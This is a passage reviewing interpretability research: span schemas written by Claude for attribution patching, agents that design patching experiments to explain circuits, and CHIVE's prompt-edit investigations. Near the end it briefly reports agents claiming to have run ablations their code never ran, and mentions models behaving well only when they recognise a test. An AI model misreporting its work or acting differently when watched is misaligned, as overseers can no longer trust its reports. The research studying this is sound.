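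The software checks only the form of the labels, because it can't tell whether a token belongs in the span described. Incorrect labels therefore stayed in the data if they were valid in form. To measure how often Claude labelled spans correctly, a person applied Claude's schemas to each template by hand. Claude's spans matched the person's in 81.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task and method.

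Labels can be correct and still follow an unhelpful schema. One printed example divides "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to" into eight spans, and puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span for the main characters. The labels pass every check, but the schema adds together the scores of the two names when the task is to choose between them.

### What the mask adds

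Claude sees only the text, so its schema may not follow the divisions that matter to the model under study. Haklay and colleagues therefore also tested a version that supplies a mask, which marks the tokens with the most influence on that model's output. The influence of the token at position *t* is

s(t) = ‖e(t) · ∂m/∂e(t)‖

where *e(t)* is the token's embedding. A softmax turns the scores for a prompt into positive shares that add up to 1. The mask marks every token whose share is above 1/n, where *n* is the number of tokens.

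For example, the printed prompt "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to" has 15 tokens, so the threshold is 1/15, or about 0.067. Four tokens exceed it: "Matthew", "afterwards" and both mentions of "Michael". Claude is instructed to give a token its own span if the masks mark that token or its role in many prompts. For prompts like this one, it returned a schema with separate spans for the two people at the start.

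The mask doesn't mark the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Claude still puts it in a separate span because the instructions require this for the last token of every prompt. The researchers therefore built some knowledge of how language models work into a procedure they describe as fully automated.

They also measured influence in two other ways, both of which replaced activations with averages from ordinary text. The resulting schemas were similar, and they chose the gradient method because it needs no replacement data.

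### Human and model-written schemas compared

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Their main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's.

They plot both scores against circuit size but don't tabulate them at fixed sizes. The plots cover roughly 32 to 131,000 connections for GPT-2 small, and 2,000 to 8 million for Llama-3-8B. On all the tasks, circuits that distinguished positions became faithful at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Circuits that don't distinguish positions are larger partly because they have to include each connection at every position, useful or not.

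The table compares the schemas. It includes a third task, from the Winobias benchmark, in which Llama-3-8B has to decide who a pronoun refers to and often follows gender stereotypes instead of the meaning. The middle column gives the share of spans on which Claude and a person agreed.

| Task and model | Agreement, Claude alone / with mask | Circuits compared with those from the human schema |
|---|---|---|
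| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 100% / 100% | Claude alone: less faithful at small sizes. With mask: no significant difference |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 88.3% / 86.8% | Claude alone: less faithful, though by much less on the soft measure. With mask: close |
| Indirect object, Llama-3-8B | 96.0% / 96.3% | No significant difference for either |
| Pronouns, Llama-3-8B | 89.0% / 98.6% | Claude alone: less faithful. With mask: comparable, but the human schema tended to need fewer connections |

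On the Greater-Than task, the schema that Claude wrote without the mask put all four digits of the first year in one span. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits 1741 into two tokens, "17" and "41". The human schema and the one written with the mask both put these tokens in separate spans.

The token "41" determines which completions are late enough. The corrupted prompt changes only that token, so patching at "17" has no effect. When one span covers both tokens, each useful connection from "41" brings a useless one from "17" into the circuit. This probably explains why the schema's circuits did worse at small sizes and became more faithful as they grew.

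The checks couldn't have prevented this. Claude applied the schema consistently and a person agreed with every label, so the schema scored 100 per cent on both validity and agreement. Only the mask, or a person who knew the task, indicated that the year should be split.

In an appendix that shows all three runs, Haklay and colleagues report no significant difference between the three kinds of schema for the indirect-object task on Llama-3-8B. In the main text, however, they report that Claude's schemas led to slightly more faithful circuits than the human one, and suggest that a schema designed for GPT-2 small may not suit a larger model. This comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that each model needs its own schema.

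Greater-Than has no results for Llama-3-8B because that model's tokeniser splits a year into three digits and one digit. The prompt ends with two digits of a year, which the model has presumably seldom seen followed by another two-digit number, and the model answered none of the prompts correctly. No schema can correct for this, since the prompts don't produce the behaviour under study.

### Pairs still need equal lengths

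A schema lines up different examples in a dataset, so a pair about Mary and a pair about Siobhan can contribute to the same circuit. It doesn't line up the two prompts within a pair, because the span score is a sum of token scores, each of which compares the clean and corrupted activations at one token position. A pair that replaces Mary with Siobhan therefore remains misaligned.

The experiments avoided this problem. In Greater-Than, replacing the last two digits of the year leaves the token count unchanged. The indirect-object prompts use names that are each one token in GPT-2 small, so prompt length varies between templates but not within a pair. Haklay and colleagues mention "Black Plague" as an event that could share a span with "war", but every event in the dataset they used has the same number of tokens.

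Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) later used PEAP without schemas in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied how language models grade text from 1 to 5. One of their tasks pairs a five-star review with a one-star review, and each prompt ends with the same request for a rating. They note that PEAP requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so they kept only pairs of equal length. This left 145 to 200 pairs for most of their five tasks and up to 500 for the largest.

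To combine pairs of different lengths, Feldhus and colleagues counted positions from the end of the prompt. This aligns the request for a rating across pairs, but not the words of the reviews. The 40th token from the end might be an adjective in one pair and a comma in another. Even within a pair, two reviews of equal length have unrelated words at most positions. The two reviews also differ in topic, grammar and word order, and the scores can reflect those differences. Feldhus and colleagues argue instead that only the content differs, so the scores must reflect how the model evaluates content.

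The method still found compact circuits. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the two ratings, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. Perhaps the most important connections are in the shared request at the end, where the alignment is exact. If so, counting from the end may be enough for tasks like these but would be less suitable when the model has to combine particular words from the middle of a prompt.

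### Labelling a contrast that someone else has chosen

In Haklay and colleagues' procedure, Claude labels existing prompts and doesn't assess whether the corrupted ones isolate the right information.

In the pronoun task, the same schema would have fitted several different comparisons. One of the task's sentences is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". A corrupted prompt could change "she" to "he", or it could swap the doctor and the nurse. Haklay and colleagues point out that different choices would isolate different parts of the mechanism. They wanted to isolate the whole mechanism for resolving pronouns, not just the part that encodes gender bias, so they replaced activations with averages over 16 examples that covered all the variants.

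## Research agents that write their own patching prompts

An agent can also choose the contrast itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) and asked it to explain what each component of a known circuit does. The agent writes new prompts, runs patching experiments and revises its explanation as results come in.

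### The agent's tools and instructions

For each circuit, the agent receives 20 prompts from the task and a list of the circuit's components, which it analyses one at a time. It has four tools. The first shows how much a head attends to each earlier token. The second, the logit lens, converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next words. The third numbers the tokens in a prompt. The fourth patches a component's output from a counterfactual run into a clean one and reports how the probabilities of chosen tokens change.

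The patching tool takes a separate position for each prompt, so the agent can copy an activation from position 16 of one prompt to position 14 of another. This makes unequal prompt lengths much less of a problem than in attribution patching, but the agent has to name the right positions. Agents that only edit prompts and watch how the answers change, as in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, don't need to name positions because they never look inside the model.

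The instructions require the agent to use patching and encourage it to write its own counterfactual prompts rather than reuse supplied ones. They also call for counterfactuals that separate a word's meaning from its position.

The agent's instructions give a poor example of a patching prompt pair. The example pairs a prompt about France and Italy with one about Austria and Germany, and patches the activation at "Germany" into the position of "Italy". If that activation encodes the country, "Berlin" should become more likely, but the instructions tell the agent to look for "Vienna". They also give the position of "Italy" as 10, although it would be 12 with GPT-2's tokeniser, or 13 if the marker that starts each text counts as a token.

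### One round of experiments

Haklay and colleagues show one round of the analysis of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) in GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads in the indirect-object circuit. The agent starts from precomputed results for ten of the supplied prompts. At the final "to", the head attends mostly to the person who isn't the giver. When Kenneth is the giver, for example, its attention to Ryan is 0.87. The head's output also strongly promotes that person's name.

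The agent proposes five explanations. The head might find recipients only after verbs of giving, or find whichever person isn't acting. It might favour the first-named person, follow a fixed position in the sentence, or combine the idea of giving with the grammar of "to". The agent then plans five experiments: trying other verbs, patching between prompts with different recipients, changing the order of the names, using a scene with three people, and applying the logit lens to the new prompts.

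For the order test, the agent writes "Kenneth and Ryan went to the house. Ryan gave a ring to" and a similar prompt about Jennifer and Stephen. The recipient comes first in both, so comparing them can't show the effect of order. Comparing the first with the supplied prompt about Kenneth and Ryan doesn't isolate order either, because the giver also changes from Kenneth to Ryan. A proper test would keep Ryan as the giver and change only the opening to "Ryan and Kenneth".

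The verb test contains a simpler mistake. The agent writes three prompts, ending in "talked to", "listened to" and "looked at", and asks for the attention from position 10 in each. If every word and full stop is one token, the first prompt has 11 tokens and the other two have 10. Position 10 therefore can't be the last word in all three, so at least one of the measurements isn't the one the agent wanted.

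The next table lists four prompts that the paper gives as examples of the agent's experimental design, including one from this verb test. The comparisons in the last column are invented.

| What the agent wants to test | Its prompt | What else could affect the result | A closer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the verb must involve giving | "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" | The object is missing, and there is no "When" clause | The same prompt ending "Sarah gave a drink to" |
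| What happens when both people act | "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" | Only Mark's name repeats, so the answer isn't ambiguous | The same prompt with James handing over the letter |
| Whether position or identity matters more | A prompt beginning "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave" | Both names repeat, and the friend is a third possible recipient | The same prompt with "Tom's friend", to test the repetition alone |
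| Whether the head works for things other than people | "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" | The next word should be "the", not "client" | "Google and Apple discussed terms. Apple sent a proposal to", against the same prompt with Mary and John |

None of the four isolates its variable, because each differs from the supplied prompts in several ways and has no matched partner. They are better as tests of how widely an explanation applies. If the head still finds the other person after "talked to" in a differently structured sentence, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on giving, but a failure is much harder to interpret.

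In its final explanation, the agent relies on one such failure to conclude that the head is specialised for human names and doesn't respond to companies or celestial bodies. If the other prompts resembled the one about the company and the client, the agent may only have found that a name-copying head has nothing to copy when the next word is "the".

The explanation also contradicts itself. It describes a head that promotes a particular name with a probability near 1, but concludes that the head carries structural information instead of identity, because patching didn't transfer specific names. The published account predicts that a Name Mover Head patched from a sentence with another recipient will push the output towards that recipient.

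One possible reason is that the tool reports probabilities. Suppose the clean prompt doesn't mention Stephen, so his name has a probability of 0.0001. A patch that raises its logit by 3 makes it about 20 times as likely, but the probability is still only 0.002, which looks like no transfer. The logit difference would have shown the change clearly. Other heads that copy the original name would also hide some of the effect.

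### A one-shot system that scored about as well

To test whether this autonomy helps, Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system that uses the same model but receives all its evidence at once and writes its explanation in a single pass. That evidence comes from the same kinds of experiment, run on ten supplied prompts with ten counterfactuals drawn at random from the task's dataset.

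The comparison covers six tasks from earlier circuit studies.

| Task | Model | Circuit | Published groups of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
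| Recalling what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The researchers analysed every component three times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Both systems agreed with the published work fairly often but not consistently, and the agent was no better overall than the one-shot system.

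The agent's prompts may still have been useful. GPT-5 only had to choose the closest of two to seven descriptions. In Greater-Than, one published group consists entirely of heads that find the start year and the other of MLP layers that compare numbers, so even a vague explanation would probably match the right one. For head 9.9, the Name Mover description is the closest whether or not the agent was right about companies, and evidence that the head works with other verbs wouldn't have raised the score.

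The two systems differ in more than their prompts. The agent can choose its experiments, reject an explanation and try again. The one-shot system can't, but its counterfactuals come from a dataset that people designed for the task. Equal scores could mean that the agent's prompts made little difference, or that its ability to revise made up for worse prompts. A fair test would run the same agent once with its own counterfactuals and once with the dataset's, but the paper doesn't include one.

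Some of the published descriptions are doubtful too. One earlier study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but across 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The label came from the indirect-object task, where the head may behave differently. In the box task, 40 heads are described as fetching the right object, but on 500 of the task's prompts, one of them attended most to that object only 2 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing such a head accurately.

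### Whether Claude already knew the circuit

The scores may also reflect the model's training data. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the indirect-object circuit and an example sentence, and asked it to list the components from memory, without web access. It named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and gave their roles correctly, but it also listed two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

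Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. Its answers also contained mistakes. Anyone who read only its explanations could easily have concluded that it didn't know the circuit.

For the box task, Claude repeatedly reported that it didn't recognise the circuit, but it still described a plausible algorithm that broadly agrees with the published one: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, then retrieve the object. Because so few behaviours are well studied and their explanations are so natural, a model can score well by guessing.

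Being able to recall a circuit doesn't prove that Claude relied on that memory, so the researchers corrupted the evidence. They replaced each experimental result with

(1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

where the permuted result contains the same numbers in random order. They ran both systems on the indirect-object task at seven noise levels from 0 to 1, three times each. Accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7 and hardly changed below that. Claude was therefore not simply reciting the published roles, since noise wouldn't have affected a recitation.

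Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the flat stretch below 0.7 is ambiguous. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the pattern may have remained visible. An invented example shows how the pattern could survive. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to Mary, 0.1 to John, 0.06 to "store" and 0.04 to "drink", and the permutation moves the 0.8 to "store" and the 0.1 to Mary. At α = 0.7, Mary receives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and "store" receives 0.58. On that prompt alone, the head wrongly appears to attend mostly to "store". But if the permutation differs from prompt to prompt, the recipient still averages about 0.42 and every other word about 0.2.

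The decline at high noise doesn't rule out an influence from memory either. The instructions tell Claude to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might ignore its memory when the evidence clearly contradicts it, but still use memory to interpret evidence that agrees.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose an evaluation that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The researchers make two exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the weights that determine where the heads attend (the KQ circuit), and the other exchanges those that determine what they copy (the OV circuit). The distance between the heads is

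distance = ½ (√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities. They average over 40 prompts.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to heads in the nearest other group. Scores range from −1 to 1. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.2. Greater-Than isn't included, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group.

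| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than chance and, on most tasks, clearly worse than the published groups. The agent's average was higher on the two indirect-object tasks and the one-shot system's was higher on the other three, but the gap clearly exceeded the variation between runs only on the box task. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also agreed better with the published ones (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). There was no such relationship for Pythia-160M (0.03).

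The measure can't be memorised, but it evaluates only the grouping, so a group gets the same score whether its description is right or completely wrong. Two heads that each have little effect on the output could also look interchangeable even if they do different things. Because Claude forms the groups after the experiments end, the score gives only very indirect evidence about the prompts.

### Circuits with a known answer

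*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits whose function is known in advance to avoid relying on uncertain published answers. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers with 163 annotated components in total.

Each transformer starts as a short program, such as one that counts or sorts. A compiler turns the program into a transformer. Further training then makes the transformer's weights more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers call the circuits semi-synthetic for this reason. They traced every component back to its step and wrote down its role. They left out two indirect-object tasks from the original collection because models might remember the answer.

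The agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the components and five examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, and then writes a plan for a causal test. The plan must state the prediction, the steps, the activations to change and the result expected if the hypothesis is right. HyVE then writes the code, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, with instructions to prefer "refute" if the evidence is ambiguous. It can try up to three hypotheses for each component.

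One of the transformers outputs, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the fractions are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, found that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its output for any other symbol, while the outputs for the other symbols were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. It proposed that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another symbol, and then did the reverse. The patches produced about 97 and 99 per cent of the predicted change.

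Changing "x" to "c" is a good contrastive test. It changes both whether the symbol is an "x" and which letter it is, but the layer barely distinguishes letters other than "x" from one another, so the effect must come from whether the symbol is an "x".

HyVE's test of the second component, an attention head, was weaker. HyVE claimed that the head computes the fraction by attending mainly to the "x" positions. It tested this by replacing the head's output with an average and checking whether the change in the model's output depended on the fraction. That can show that the head matters, but not where it attends. In the known program, the head attends equally to every position up to the current one. For c, x, a, the "x" signals are 0, 1 and 0, so equal attention gives the correct answer, 1/3. If the head gave 0.6 of its attention to "x" and 0.2 to each of the others, the answer would be 0.6.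 The judges marked the explanation partly correct.

### Results by model

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four models. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. Humans rated the test plans from 0 to 2, but for only 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
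| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Assigning a role category is easier than choosing among five options, because three of the categories apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. A program that always chose the most common category for each type of component would get 72 + 32 = 104 of the 163 right, or 64 per cent, without running an experiment. The quality of the descriptions is a better measure of performance, and the best model scored only 0.59 on it.

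GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't run them. Claude was better at running tests but planned them less well. Common coding errors included using arrays of the wrong shape and miscounting positions because of the marker that starts each sequence. The miscounting is similar to the mistake in the verb test on head 9.9.

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its causal tests. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the agent and the one-shot system, because everything up to the first hypothesis stays the same. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83 to 69 per cent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent with Claude, but only by 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. The tests therefore helped Gemini and Claude. However, removing them also removed the chance to revise a hypothesis, so the gain may not come from the tests alone.

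They then tested the agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. The researchers worked out the roles of its ten components themselves, partly by patching between sums that differ in one number. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that caused it.

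Claude used a failed test to revise its hypothesis about one attention head. It first proposed that this head was the main carrier of the third number, but removing the head didn't reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and removed it together with two others that carry the same number. Accuracy fell well below the level with only those two removed, which agrees with the researchers' finding.

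### What each kind of answer key can measure

Researchers can use a known program to show that a specific claim is false, such as the claim that a head attends mainly to "x". If they match explanations to published findings instead, they learn only which existing description is closest, and the agent may have remembered that answer, or it may be ambiguous or wrong. But the published circuits come from naturally trained models that process English, where good contrastive pairs are hard to write. The benchmark's inputs are short sequences of symbols, and replacing one symbol keeps the length the same and can't change the grammar or tone. The problems with the prompt about the company and the client can't arise there, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can write good pairs in ordinary language.

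Checking an agent's conclusion against a known answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. On 31 of the benchmark's tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same model but not HyVE's fixed steps. Both identified the task correctly in 76.7 per cent of cases. But Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from the input and output examples without loading the transformer.

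*MechEvalAgent*, which presents a framework for checking such research, describes agents that claim to have run ablations when their code shows they did not. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the framework, Tan (2025) argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing them and deciding whether to trust them.

The ratings of HyVE's test plans are the closest measure of whether an agent has chosen the right contrast. The two human raters agreed only modestly on them, even though they were given the hypothesis and the correct role. Their kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for the role descriptions was 0.83.

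## Agents that edit realistic prompts to explain behaviour

Agents such as HyVE explain the components of a circuit that someone has already found. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) starts earlier, with ordinary conversations in which nobody has yet picked a behaviour to study. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how CHIVE's agents look for odd responses, edit the prompt to test possible causes, and count how often the odd response recurs.

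Each successful edit in CHIVE gives two prompts, one that usually produces the behaviour and one that usually doesn't, and these could be the start of a contrastive pair. CHIVE doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can't find a circuit.

### From a conversation to a tested cause

The model under study first answers each prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the responses differ. The main runs used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

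Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each prompt with all its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. CHIVE continues if the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. Claude also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results.

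Next, an agent running on the same model proposes causes and tests them, usually with 10 to 15 edits. For each edit, it collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question about each. The effect of the edit is the change in the share of "yes" answers. The agent has to test rival explanations as well as its leading one.

Finally, Opus 4.6 scores the explanation from 1 to 10 against the full record of experiments. It also checks whether the description of each edit matches what changed in the text. Karvonen and colleagues average five scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge works separately from the agent, but it is the same model and may miss the same errors.

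When the researchers turn the edits into test questions, they count an effect as real if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as absent if it moves the rate by no more than 15. They leave out everything in between.

Screening took the most human work. When Claude had only a written rubric, it flagged behaviours that were uninteresting and too similar, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its choices and revised the instructions and examples. There are now 185 examples.

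### A function with misleading parameter names

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

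The agent's report lists nine edits.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% | −70 |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% | −80 |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | −77 |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
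| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% | −13 |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% | −43 |

The agent concluded that "max" and "min" together lead Gemma to expect a range between those two values. The edits support this well. If the two names acted independently, the error rates for each alone would predict about 20 per cent with both, far below the observed 87. However, the test of "max" alone renamed the other parameter to "offset", which describes what that parameter does and may have helped Gemma.

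Using several edits also lets one edit control for a flaw in another. Changing the names to "a" and "b" removes the suggestion of a range, but it also replaces familiar words with single letters. Changing them to "multiplier" and "offset" removes the suggestion while still using words, and the error still nearly disappears. Changing them to "upper" and "lower" suggests a range without using the original words, and much of the error remains.

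The agent's treatment of the last edit is less convincing. Asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, yet the report lists the hypothesis behind this edit as refuted because the error persisted. The edit shows that the names are not the only influence, though it does not show that Gemma was deliberately overlooking a bug.

The fixed question is also flawed, because it counts a response as "no" whether Gemma gives the right range or no range at all. The agent's report describes the "no" answers as correct ranges, which the question alone can't establish.

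### How many edits, and who checked them

Karvonen and colleagues list 5,030 investigations across three models and two sources of prompts, the second of which was Petri, a tool that generates test scenarios for models. At 10 to 15 edits per investigation, the total is roughly 50,000 to 75,000 edits. An evaluation run cost about $1.90 per investigation in Claude fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

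Claude selected up to four edits from each investigation, two that supported the explanation and two that ruled out alternatives. This gave 15,893 edits, which went through three filters:

- A language model discarded edits whose proposed mechanism was too vague. The researchers also balanced the numbers of effective and ineffective edits, which left 6,966.
- An agent made each edit again from its written description. The result had to match the first one, and 6,179 edits passed.
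- Sonnet 4.6 compared the original and edited prompts without seeing the results, and flagged any edit that changed more than one variable. This left 5,643.

The last filter removed 536 edits, or 9 per cent of those that passed the other two. Karvonen and colleagues report no human check of the edits, so the number of confounded edits that Sonnet missed is unknown. Sonnet made a harmless error in its published description of the "a" and "b" edit, where it wrote that the body of the function stayed identical, although the body has to use the new names too.

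### What 30 responses establish

Repeated sampling separates the effect of an edit from the model's ordinary variation. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p₁* before the edit and *p₂* after it, with *n* responses each time, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the "a" and "b" edit, the rates are 26/30 and 1/30. The difference is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.07. At about 12 standard errors, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

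Small differences are much less certain. The explanatory comment lowered the error rate by 13 percentage points with a standard error of 10, so the true effect could plausibly be between a 7-point rise and a 33-point fall. By the 15-point rule, this edit counts as having no effect.

None of this shows that an edit changed only one variable, because all 30 responses come from the same edited text. If the edit also changed something else, collecting more responses only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect, as adding more confounded film reviews would.

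Even a one-word edit can have this problem. In an earlier run, Gemma had to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story, and the explanation was that a concrete group of recipients suggests charity while a diffuse one doesn't. But giving fans more than they expected also sounds like giving a good performance. Changing "Crew" to "Critics" would help separate the two explanations, since critics are a fairly concrete group but the phrase would still suggest a performance.

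Making the edit again from its description can reveal whether a slip in the first version caused the effect, since the second version probably wouldn't contain the same slip. It wouldn't reveal a confound in the description itself, such as the two meanings of "Fans".

Another useful control is to reword the prompt as much as the targeted edit does, but without changing its meaning. If this changes the behaviour as much as the targeted edit, the targeted change probably isn't responsible. In *Compared to What?* (2026), GPT-5.2 writes these paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to match the number of changed tokens. It immediately matched a one-token edit to a patient's 58-token question, but reached only 142 changed tokens when the target was 222. CHIVE's ineffective edits are a weaker control because they weren't matched in size to the effective ones.

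### Reading activations did not help predict the results

Karvonen and colleagues used the filtered edits to test three interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study:

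- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, whose features come with short written labels.

The researchers repeated the test with two other models in Claude's place. The next table gives these two models' scores on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would give 0.5.

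| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second model under study and for Claude with more or fewer tool calls.

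The tools changed Claude's answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on ineffective edits but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on effective ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the effective edits.

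Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could change them would come close to running the experiment. Their results therefore aren't evidence against activation patching. They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, and that tools may need access to the model's weights or circuits. The test also suits methods that only observe behaviour. In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, one of the researchers points out that every behaviour in the test depends on an editable feature of the prompt. He expects interpretability to help more where such edits are hard, for example when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

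### Patching by position in the response

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) use activation patching to trace the effect of a change to a realistic prompt. They asked two small reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. The posts describe real ethical disputes, with verdicts from other readers.

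The researchers created the counterfactual prompts without a language model. They used one template for every post and added the same sentence to half the prompts: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." They based it on earlier work about monitoring models' reasoning.

The added sentence reduced agreement with the readers' verdicts from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for Gemma and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for DeepSeek. The responses seldom mentioned it. In samples of 500, a keyword search followed by a manual check found 4 acknowledgements from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

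Free-form responses to the two prompts wouldn't match token for token, so Im and colleagues use the same response for both. They take a response that the model has already written, place it after each prompt and record the model's next-token probabilities at every point in it.

The prompts still have different lengths, so the researchers count positions relative to the response. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens without the suggestion and 214 with it. The fifth token of the response is then at position 205 in one run and 219 in the other, and the patch copies the activation between those positions. The question just before the response is also the same in both prompts, so its tokens have exact counterparts. The suggestion's tokens have no counterparts, so this method can't patch them.

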